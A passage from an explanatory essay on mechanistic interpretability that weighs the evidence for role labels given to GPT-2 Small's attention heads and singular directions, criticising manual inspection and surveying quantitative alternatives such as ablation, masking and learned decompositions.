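# Evidence for the Roles of Neural Network Components: Limits of Manual Inspection and Quantitative Alternatives

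## What it means to give part of a network a role

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. Nobody writes down what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out what each part of a trained network contributes to its output. A component is a part that they can study on its own. A role claim is a statement that a component performs a particular function, such as copying names from earlier in a text.

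Most claims about a component's role start from manual inspection, in which a researcher looks at how the component behaves on selected examples and proposes a function that fits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do, and validating the descriptions, and it treats each description as a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Several quantitative tests exist, but they differ a good deal in what they can establish, partly because a short label like "copies names" can stand for claims of very different strength.

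### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Language models of the GPT family are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that suits the study of components. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final token into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the one the model predicts as most likely to come next.

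Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. A head moves information from one token's position to another's, using two separable parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones. These weights add up to one, and researchers call them the attention pattern. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight is large. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes into the residual stream, given the tokens that received weight. The MLP layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, without moving information between positions.

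Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher can isolate what a single head contributed to a logit. It therefore makes sense to ask what a head does, though the answer may be long.

### One small model and three tasks

Much of the research on role claims uses GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 124 million parameters, few by current standards. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which gives 144 heads and 12 MLP layers to explain. Researchers number both layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses that head as its main case and tests its method on three tasks introduced in earlier studies.

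The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, so giving the name that is not repeated solves the task. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in this example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used 15 templates to generate 100,000 such prompts and found an average logit difference of 3.56. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name also beats every other token. The same study attributes the task's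 continued use to its single-token answer, which is easy to score, and its templates, which let researchers vary names, places and objects at will.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a simple arithmetic task, Greater-Than, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. The prompts include only years that the model reads as two tokens, such as 17 and 32, so it only has to supply the second. On average, valid endings received 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. The components that compare the years are mostly MLP layers near the end of the model, and attention heads bring them the starting year. Role claims can therefore cover MLP layers as well as attention heads.

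In the gender pronoun task, which Chris Mathwin and colleagues devised in 2023, the model completes a tag question. For example, it should continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), MLP layers matter more on this task than on IOI.

### How the IOI heads got their names

Wang and colleagues wanted to find the circuit for IOI, the set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. They relied on two kinds of intervention that are used throughout this field.

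Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual, and then measure how much worse the output gets. They replace the contribution with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt.

Activation patching takes a component's activation, the numbers it outputs, from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. If the model's answer changes, the component carried information that the answer depends on.

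*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, treats such interventions as one operation, in which a researcher sets a component to a value it would not otherwise have had and compares the outputs.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched each head in turn with its activation from a prompt containing three unrelated names, letting the change travel only along the direct path from that head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply. At the last token of the prompt, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, which suggested that they find the correct name and copy it, so they were called "name mover heads". Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and continued in this way back toward the input.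 At each stage they used an intervention to identify the heads, then proposed what the heads were for by looking at their attention patterns. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Function on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at each token, which token came just before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
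| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the subject |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace the name movers when these are ablated |

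The evidence for these roles is less uniform than the names suggest. Wang and colleagues ran several dedicated experiments on the name movers, but report skipping some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They took the term "induction head" from earlier work, and note that these heads serve a different purpose in this circuit from the one they were named for. The backup name movers are the eight otherwise unclassified heads whose effect exceeded 2% once the name movers were removed, a threshold that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. These heads vary in behavior. Four act much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and one prefers the subject, which is the wrong answer.

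### Four claims behind one name

When somebody writes that head 9.6 is a name mover, they may mean any of the following:

1. Head 9.6 is active on the IOI task.
2. The model's answer on the IOI task depends on head 9.6.
3. Head 9.6 contributes to the answer by copying a name.
4. Head 9.6 copies names wherever it is active.

Each statement is stronger than the one before it, and papers often use evidence for a weaker one to support a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by whether they need evidence of association, of intervention or of what would have happened otherwise, and finds that researchers repeatedly describe mere associations in causal language. Researchers can avoid this by asking what observation would refute each claim.

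Activity is the easiest to establish. Attention weights add up to one, so every head attends to something on every prompt, and a large weight alone does not establish activity. A head can be called active if its attention or output changes with the features of the prompt that matter for the task. This claim would be false of head 9.6 if the head kept its attention on, say, the first token and wrote nearly the same vector whichever names the prompt contained. The head's measured attention to the indirect object rules this out, but does not show whether anything later in the model uses what the head writes.

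Testing whether a model depends on a component requires an intervention, such as the patching experiment. The claim of dependence would have failed if replacing head 9.6's activation had left the logit difference unchanged. However, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Their appendix also reports results from a reduced model in which every head outside the circuit was fixed at its average. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing head 9.6 as well raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. So the intact model computes its answer partly through head 9.6, but it can perform nearly as well without it. Anyone who claims dependence therefore has to specify the conditions, and an ablation that has little effect is only weak evidence against the claim when other heads can compensate.

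Even a solid causal effect doesn't establish a head's function. A head could widen the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" by lowering the logit of "John", without copying anything. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position early in the model, passed it through the head's OV part as if the head attended only to that position, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A score near that average would have refuted the claim that these heads copy names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies all three heads the same way from their weights alone, which is good support from a different method.

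The wording of the function also matters. Saying that head 9.6 "copies the name it attends to" is consistent with these tests, but saying that it "works out which name is the indirect object" is not. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with the output those heads gave on prompts where the two people had swapped roles. The name movers then attended to the subject and copied it, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. Most of the choosing therefore happens upstream of head 9.6.

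The claim that a head performs its function wherever it is active is the hardest to support, because IOI prompts are a tiny part of what a language model processes. No finite set of examples can prove the claim, and one clear class of ordinary text on which head 9.6 has a strong effect and does something other than copy names would refute it. The evidence so far is mixed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used a second network to split the output of GPT-2 Small's attention layers into recurring patterns, or features. On ordinary text, some of the features predict a name that has already occurred, and heads 9.9 and 9.6 contribute most to these, which gives the label some support. But Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, and most of the name movers, including backups, helped predict the next token there too. Names have no special place in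 such sequences, so at least some of these heads may copy more than names.

Heads in general are harder to assign a single role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* reports that an annotator examined the top ten features of every head in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 of 144 heads whose features were all closely related. The study infers that over 90% of heads perform at least two tasks, though I would not rely on the exact figure.

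Whether a head has several roles depends on how broad a description one accepts. The annotator classed head 5.10 as having several because its features concern unrelated contexts, though according to the study, "context head" might cover them all. No observation can refute a label vague enough to fit any head.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In *HeadVis*, they examined its heads on a broad range of text. One head, already known for helping to compute the width of a line, also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. In their experience, a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely gives a fair picture of what it does elsewhere.

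*Copy Suppression* argues that head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, is an exception, with a single main role across the whole training distribution. On this account, the head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. If so, the IOI study found a real function but described it too narrowly. Head 9.6 may lack a single role even within the IOI task. Ahmad and colleagues argue that on IOI prompts it combines several subfunctions, each along its own singular direction, one of the orthogonal pieces into which its weight matrices can be split.

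## Reading directions by hand: the case of one attention head

In a study presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Ahmad and colleagues split the weight matrices of head 9.6 into singular directions to separate the head's subfunctions. They used an optimisation procedure to select the directions needed for the task, then labelled some of them by looking at their scores on individual tokens. Although the selection is quantitative, the labelling is still manual inspection of a smaller component than usual, and the selection results provide little evidence about whether the labels are right.

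### How a matrix splits into directions

A head uses a single matrix M, the product of its query and key weights, to compute how much one token attends to another. If xᵢ is the vector of the querying token, which receives information, and xⱼ is the vector of a token it may attend to, their attention score is xᵢMxⱼ. The head divides all scores by a constant, which is 8 in GPT-2 Small, and turns them into attention weights with the softmax function, which gives higher scores larger weights. Ahmad and colleagues append a 1 to every vector so that M can include the head's bias terms.

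Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. A small example:

```
|  6    8 |     |  6    8 |     |  0    0 |
|  4   -3 |  =  |  0    0 |  +  |  4   -3 |
```

Each piece consists of a left vector u and a right vector v, both of length one, and a singular value σ that gives the size of the piece. The first piece has σ₁ = 10, u₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The second has σ₂ = 5, u₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The two left vectors are perpendicular, and so are the two right vectors. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix M of each head has 64 singular values above zero and therefore 64 directions. Ahmad and colleagues number these directions from the largest singular value to the smallest, starting with S1.

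Direction k adds σₖ(xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ) to the attention score, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the example matrix belongs to a head that can attend to token A, with vector (2, 1), or token B, with vector (1, 2).

| Querying token | Attended token | From direction 1 | From direction 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| (1, 1) | B | 22 | −2 | 20 |
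| (1, −1) | A | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| (1, −1) | B | 22 | 2 | 24 |

Direction 2 raises A and lowers B for one querying token and does the opposite for the other. The right vector vₖ determines how a direction ranks the tokens the head could attend to. The querying token determines how strongly that ranking affects the attention scores and which end of it scores higher. A label such as "high for names, low for verbs" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the querying token.

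The same decomposition works for a head's OV part. Each direction writes a fixed vector into the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the prompt. A researcher can pass the fixed vector through the model's final matrix to see which tokens it promotes.

### Selecting directions with masks

To find which directions a task needs, Ahmad and colleagues gave every direction in every attention head and MLP layer a mask, a number between 0 and 1. In a QK matrix, the mask multiplies the direction's contribution, so a mask of 0 deletes the direction. In OV and MLP matrices, a mask of 0 keeps the direction but replaces its input with the one from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different correct answer. Intermediate values blend the two inputs.

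The model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure adjusts only the masks, so as to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ · (sum of all masks)

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how much the masked model's next-token probabilities differ from the full model's and is zero when they are identical. The second is an L1 penalty, with λ set to 0.00015, which adds a small amount to the loss for every direction kept. A direction keeps a high mask only if removing it would worsen the output by more than this amount. Because the procedure adjusts all masks together, it can drop a direction whose effect other directions duplicate.

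Ahmad and colleagues trained the masks on 1,000 prompts for IOI, 1,000 for gender pronouns and 2,000 for Greater-Than. They counted a direction as removed if its mask ended at or below 0.01.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
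| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

A KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model typically gives about a fifth less probability to the tokens the full model would produce. The masked model loses little on gender pronouns, but its accuracy on IOI drops by a noticeable nine percentage points. Even so, the result shows that a small minority of directions can account for most of the model's performance.

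The Greater-Than result is harder to interpret. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models rank the same token first, and on this task they agree only a third of the time. The disagreement may be harmless, since many endings are valid for each prompt and a small shift in probability can replace one valid year with another. It may also mean that the masked model often picks years that are too early. The probability difference that Hanna and colleagues used for this task would distinguish the two cases, but Ahmad and colleagues report neither that measure nor accuracy. Their statement that over 95% of directions can be removed "with minimal impact on performance" therefore lacks support on Greater-Than.

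Two comparisons support the masks. Ahmad and colleagues report that the selected directions reproduce the full model's output much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values. They also find higher average QK masks in heads from the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues than in other heads, especially in the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers. The procedure had no information about that circuit, so the agreement is evidence that it finds heads relevant to the task, though not evidence about the role of any single direction inside those heads.

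### The labels for head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues label three QK directions of head 9.6:

| Direction | Label | Evidence on IOI prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Detects the start of the sequence | The first token scores far higher than all others | 0.53 |
| S7 | Separates entities from actions | Entities average +3.52, actions −4.44 | 0.64 |
| S28 | Marks salient entities | First mentions of names score highest | 0.97 |

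S1 shows the clearest pattern, and Ahmad and colleagues found similar directions in other heads, including S1 of head 10.0. But the label only describes where the high score falls, not why a head that copies names would need to single out the first token.

In the study's example prompt for S7, "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", "Jerry" scores +2.87 and "Mary" +2.78, while "went" scores −4.33 and "gave" −4.17. The table's averages for entities and actions differ by 7.96, with standard deviations of 1.42 and 0.68, so the two groups hardly overlap. The effect on attention is moderate. If the values are scores before the division by 8, as the study's formula implies, the division reduces the average gap to about 1, and S7 alone would give an entity about 2.7 times the attention weight of an action.

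S7 convincingly separates entities from actions, but Ahmad and colleagues' description of it as "a semantic filter" is less convincing. The description implies that the direction responds to meaning rather than grammar, but in these templates the entities are nouns and the actions are verbs, so "separates nouns from verbs" fits the same numbers. Testing a noun that names an action, such as "departure", would help decide between the two descriptions, because they predict different scores for it.

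The study's own scores only partly support the label for S28. As expected for a direction that marks entities, first mentions of "Jerry", "Kevin" and "Susan" score high (5.68, 5.22 and 4.05), and "the" and "of" score low (0.50 and 0.15). But "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second mentions of "Kevin" and "Marilyn", which score only 2.07. "And" stands between the two names near the beginning of the prompt, so S28 may partly track position. Ahmad and colleagues note that the direction is sensitive to position but keep the label.

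The masks cannot settle such questions, because the procedure compares only the model's outputs and uses no information about roles. S7 would have a mask of 0.64 whether it separated entities from actions, nouns from verbs, or some other pair that no one has considered. Even so, according to the study, a higher mask indicates that a direction contributes more to its functional role. For QK directions, the mask is also a multiplier, so the masked model uses S1 at about half its normal strength.

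Directions with the same number in different heads need not share a function, because the number gives only the rank of a singular value within one head. Ahmad and colleagues label S7 a start-of-sequence detector in head 9.9, another name mover, but in head 10.0 they again find that S7 separates entities from verbs.

### A preference barely above chance

The study's most ambitious label is for S20 of head 10.0. Ahmad and colleagues report that this direction has a statistical preference for the indirect object, the correct answer, and scores it higher in about 54–59% of cases. They do not give a chance level or specify what the indirect object was compared with. If it was compared with the other person in the prompt, a direction with no preference would reach about 50%, and one that always scores the first name higher would reach 57% if the indirect object came first in 57% of the prompts.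 If the indirect object had to outscore both mentions of the subject, chance would be about a third, and the result would be more impressive.

Ahmad and colleagues also write that 54–59% closely mirrors the model's success rate on the task, though their results table gives that rate as 79%. The 54–59% figure is compatible with a weak preference for the indirect object, but readers should want to see the result broken down by whether the prompt mentions the indirect object first or second.

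### Directions that look relevant and have masks near zero

Some of the best evidence against labelling directions by their patterns comes from the study's own appendix. On Greater-Than prompts, the model needs the last two digits of the starting year, and several QK directions of head 9.1 give that token their highest score:

| Direction of head 9.1 | Prompts where the year token scores highest | Average score | Mask |
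|---|---|---|---|
| S31 | 100% | 7.09 | 1.00 |
| S3 | 99.8% | 4.79 | 1.00 |
| S26 | 90.9% | 1.86 | 0.00003 |
| S59 | 81.8% | 2.94 | 1.00 |
| S37 | 81.5% | 4.71 | 1.00 |
| S32 | 72.7% | 3.90 | 1.00 |

A consistent pattern is poor evidence that a task depends on a direction. The procedure removed S26 but kept S59, S37 and S32 at full strength, even though S26 looks like a more reliable year detector than the other three when judged by patterns alone. S26 has the lowest average score in the table, and the remaining directions already point to the same token, so S26 probably adds little to the masked model. In the full model, it still adds to the score of the year token.

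Similarly, in head 6.9, S7 gives the year token the highest score in 83.3% of prompts but has a mask near zero, while S20 does so in only 66.7% and has a mask of 0.99. All the percentages reported for this head are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that they may come from only a few distinct prompts.

In the gender pronoun task, the direction L11.H7.SV0 belongs to the OV part of head 11.7. Ahmad and colleagues number these directions from zero, so SV0 has the largest singular value. It most strongly promotes the tokens "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". Its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of any other direction in the study's table of gender and number directions. Judging by these tokens and its singular value, it looks like the model's main way of producing "she".

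L11.H7.SV0 barely distinguishes the genders. The number that multiplies its output averages 0.755 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that call for "she". L10.H9.SV0 promotes similar tokens, but its multiplier changes from −0.273 to +0.652. The procedure gave L10.H9.SV0 a mask of 1.00 and L11.H7.SV0 a mask of 0.000013.

The near-zero mask does not establish that L11.H7.SV0 has no effect. For an OV direction, such a mask means that the masked model can take the direction's input from a corrupted prompt without much harm. If the input produces almost the same multiplier on the original and corrupted prompts, the swap changes almost nothing, however much the direction affects the output. L11.H7.SV0 does not help the model choose between "he" and "she", but it could still raise the logits of feminine words by the same amount on every prompt.

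### What the study left untested

Ahmad and colleagues altered gender-related OV directions and measured the effect on pronouns, but they did not test the labels for head 9.6 in a comparable way. They did not intervene on S1, S7 or S28 individually, so the study does not show how removing S7 alone would affect the head's attention or the logit difference.

Their claim that S1 and S7 of head 9.6 have the same functions on every task also has little support. They call these functions "universal", but illustrate them with single instances of attention scores from the last token of a prompt. A few well-chosen prompts can show that a pattern occurs outside IOI, but not how often it occurs.

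The study is open about much of this. It lists five limitations:

- It analyses each matrix separately, which may hide behaviour that arises from several components together.
- It assumes that singular directions correspond to interpretable and causally relevant subroutines, and concedes that this lacks formal justification.
- The masks can scale the singular directions but cannot rotate them, so the procedure cannot find a better set of directions.
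- The evidence covers only standard tasks and GPT-2 Small.
- The causal role of each direction remains unresolved, because a mask that preserves the output does not separate causes from correlates.

The assumption that head 9.6 computes along its singular directions matters most for the labels. If it is false, even a perfect description of S7 would describe an artefact of the decomposition.

### Are singular directions the right units?

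Singular directions are appealing in practice because anyone can compute them from the weights without training another network. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* studies MLP layers in the GPT-2 family and treats each direction as a unit that detects a pattern in the input and writes a corresponding output. It reports that this approach is orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network to stand in for the model, and argues that it avoids their approximation errors.

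Adding up exactly to the original weights is not enough to single out the SVD, though. The example matrix at the start of this section also splits by columns:

```
|  6    8 |     |  6    0 |     |  0    8 |
|  4   -3 |  =  |  4    0 |  +  |  0   -3 |
```

Both pieces have rank one and their sum is exact, but infinitely many splits have these properties. The SVD also requires the left vectors to be at right angles to each other, and the right vectors to be at right angles to each other. When two singular values are equal, more than one split meets this condition too. A network has no evident reason to arrange its computations this way, so the case for singular directions needs some link between the geometry of the weights and the features, which are the properties of the text that the model represents as vectors.

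Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) looked for alignment between an attention head's singular vectors and features in a toy model where they could observe the features directly (*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*). The model had to store 20 features in 10-dimensional vectors. Its attention head learned to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the querying token and another in the attended token. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the corresponding left and right singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger version with 20 pairs of features, every pair aligned with its own singular direction.

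Part of the explanation is that the head has to respond to one pair of features and ignore the rest, which pulls its main direction towards that pair. The features that matter to the head also become orthogonal to the others, because this reduces interference when the model reconstructs its input. Franco and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair, the left singular vector after training is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature in the querying token and Σ describes how the features are spread. The right singular vector has the same form for the attended token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vectors match the features exactly. Otherwise, they match versions of the features whose directions are adjusted for correlations with other features.

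Features in real models are not spread evenly. When Franco and colleagues fixed the toy model's features at levels of unevenness estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. This is a clear relationship, but a loose one for reading a precise function off a single direction.

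Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment in real models. If a head's singular directions match features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few relevant features, then a few directions should account for most of the attention. They checked this on IOI prompts with the relevant heads of Pythia-160M, which has public snapshots from throughout its training. By the end of training, one to four directions were typically enough to reproduce how much higher an attended token scored than the average of the others. The number was also small for most heads in GPT-2. When they rotated the directions at random but left the singular values unchanged, the concentration disappeared. This control rules out the explanation that a few large singular values produce the effect by themselves.

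The result supports a main assumption of Ahmad and colleagues, with two reservations. First, Franco and colleagues did not directly examine features in real models, and they partly rely on earlier studies, including that of Ahmad and colleagues, for the claim that the directions are interpretable. Relying heavily on this work to support the labels for head 9.6 would therefore be partly circular. Second, concentration does not imply that each direction represents only one feature. If two features always occur together in IOI prompts, a direction that mixes them would produce the same result.

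Franco and colleagues also found that the largest contributions often come from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to how much the head uses it on actual text. *SVD-Attention (2026)* also raises the question of whether real inputs use all the directions available to a head.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the top three directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. Their best example is head 25 of layer 11, where one direction links words about festivals with words for holidays and seasons, and another responds to phrases of the form "from [place]". They set the singular value of the festival direction to zero, a test Ahmad and colleagues did not run on head 9.6, and the head's attention between "Halloween" and "pumpkin"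 weakened. The formula for attention scores guarantees that removing a direction removes its contribution, so the result confirms that the contribution was large for these two words, but not that the direction is about festivals in general.

Many of the directions that Cho and colleagues labelled received a score of zero, meaning that the label failed to predict where the direction was active. They do not treat high scores as proof of meaning, because the same labelling method produces plausible descriptions of random directions. They add that a singular direction need not have one meaning, and that one feature may be spread across several directions.

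*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that some features do. The researcher first chooses a feature, such as a word's category, and collects two groups of querying and attended token pairs, one in which the tokens match in this feature and one in which they don't. The method then averages the products of the query and key vectors within each group. The difference between the two averages isolates the part of the interaction that depends on the feature. An SVD of this difference, rather than of the weights, gives the number of dimensions involved.

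In Llama 3.1-8B, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, occupied one dimension. In prompts that place objects in labelled boxes, the objects' order usually occupied two or three dimensions and their identity nine or ten. Lee and colleagues tested these dimensions by swapping their values between tokens. For the boxes, swapping order and identity together moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping the same number of random dimensions had a negligible effect. If nine dimensions jointly represent an object's identity, labelling each one separately could easily miss what they do together.

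A different weakness of the method is that it finds only features someone thought to look for. In toy models with enough capacity, Lee and colleagues also saw heads split a multidimensional feature into independent one-dimensional parts. The unit a person names may therefore be larger than the one the model uses, so their results do not refute the idea that models use one-dimensional units.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) drop the requirements that components be orthogonal and that each belong to a single attention head. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then trained a decomposition of its weight matrices into rank-one pieces. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns. They trained the decomposition to use as few pieces as possible on each input while preserving the output when the unimportant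 pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. The masks of Ahmad and colleagues have to preserve the output under only one combination of removals.

The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and about 205 on an average token. In the attention layers, most pieces had weight in several heads. One pair of pieces in the second layer directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced this attention. If GPT-2 Small works similarly, splitting head 9.6 on its own could break a larger mechanism into fragments.

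Braun and colleagues also found a counterpart to S26 of head 9.1, a query piece that was strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs but usually affected the output only after words such as "it" or "there". A researcher judging by activity alone would have given it too broad a role.

The decomposition by Braun and colleagues is far from exact. When they kept only the pieces rated important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its training. The strict condition also held only under short searches for damaging removals. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Their pieces are thus also approximate units, and they come from a smaller model than GPT-2 Small.

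On this evidence, singular directions are a reasonable place to start looking for a head's functions, and they clearly did better than arbitrary directions in the rotation test. The evidence that each direction corresponds to one function is weaker. S7 of head 9.6 might be a complete subfunction, part of one that includes other directions or heads, or a mixture of several that IOI prompts don't separate.

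## Why patterns seen by eye can mislead, and how the problem grows with scale

A researcher could spend an afternoon looking at S7 on a wider range of text to help separate these possibilities. But GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 singular directions, and one person would need around 80 years to give each an afternoon. Faster inspection leaves more room for error, and with this many directions, even a small error rate produces many false labels.

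### Counting the work

Ahmad and colleagues find 64 directions in each QK matrix and 65 in each OV matrix, where the bias terms add one. The two matrices in an MLP layer have at most 769 and 768 directions.

| Part of GPT-2 Small | Calculation | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| QK matrices | 144 × 64 | 9,216 |
| OV matrices | 144 × 65 | 9,360 |
| MLP layers | 12 × (769 + 768) | 18,444 |
| Total | | 37,020 |

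The study labels three of the 129 directions in head 9.6. Its masks narrow the search, but about 3,200 directions remain for the IOI task alone, even after 91.3% are removed.

Suppose a researcher spends half an hour on each direction, enough to read a few dozen examples, write a label and try it on a second kind of text. Covering all of GPT-2 Small would then take about 18,500 hours, or ten years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. At five minutes per direction, it would take less than two years. A small team could therefore label everything in the model, but only if they did little to check the labels.

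Labelling directions one at a time also misses what they do together. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads compensated, and nobody could have predicted this by looking at a name mover alone. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n directions, or about 685 million pairs for 37,020 directions. At a minute per pair, checking them all would take more than 6,000 working years. Most pairs probably don't interact in any interesting way, but researchers can't tell in advance by inspection which ones do.

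The number of directions in a model built like GPT-2 is roughly four times the number of layers times the length of the residual stream vector. A model with 100 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers would have about 4 million directions, 108 times as many as GPT-2 Small, and nearly 12,000 times as many pairs of directions. Language models can now write the labels, which saves labour but does not remove the sources of error described below.

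### One attempt to inspect every head

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, few enough for one person to inspect. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an inspection of all of them, which led to the estimate that about 90% have several functions.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few vectors, called features, from a large learned collection. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer, on the outputs of its 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, Krzyzanowski looked at the ten features in which that head had the largest share, using displays of the text on which each feature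 was active.

Features in the first four layers mostly concerned single tokens and pairs of tokens. The middle layers had more abstract features, such as those for phrases that introduce a justification. The last layer mainly made grammatical adjustments.

This kind of evidence is better for suggesting that a head has several roles than for establishing that it has only one. Two unrelated features are enough to suggest a second role, but even if ten features are related, the eleventh might not be. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that they may have missed some single-role heads by failing to see what the features had in common.

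They also tested one of the heads, 10.2, by ablation. Its top features suggested that it copies digits, as in a series of captions numbered "2/8" and "5/8", and completes web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one by one. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 increased the prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer. Wang and colleagues had classed the same head as a backup name mover, so it has two or three functions, depending on whether copying digits and copying names count as one.

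Even this inspection left out the QK side, which determines where a head attends. The autoencoders also reconstructed the heads' output imperfectly. In layer 9, replacing the real output with the reconstruction recovered 83% of the performance that the model lost when the output was set to zero. Whatever accounts for the remaining 17% is not in the features, so inspecting more of them would not have revealed it.

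### A neuron that changed its meaning

A pattern can be real in one collection of text and absent from another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google introduced in 2018. They used the model's final layer to represent each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each position in the vector as a neuron. For each of a random selection of neurons, they looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values in each of four collections.

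The sentences from the question site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron with confidence. Across the four collections they studied, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

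They also tested how readily people see patterns. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the highest-scoring ones or chosen at random.

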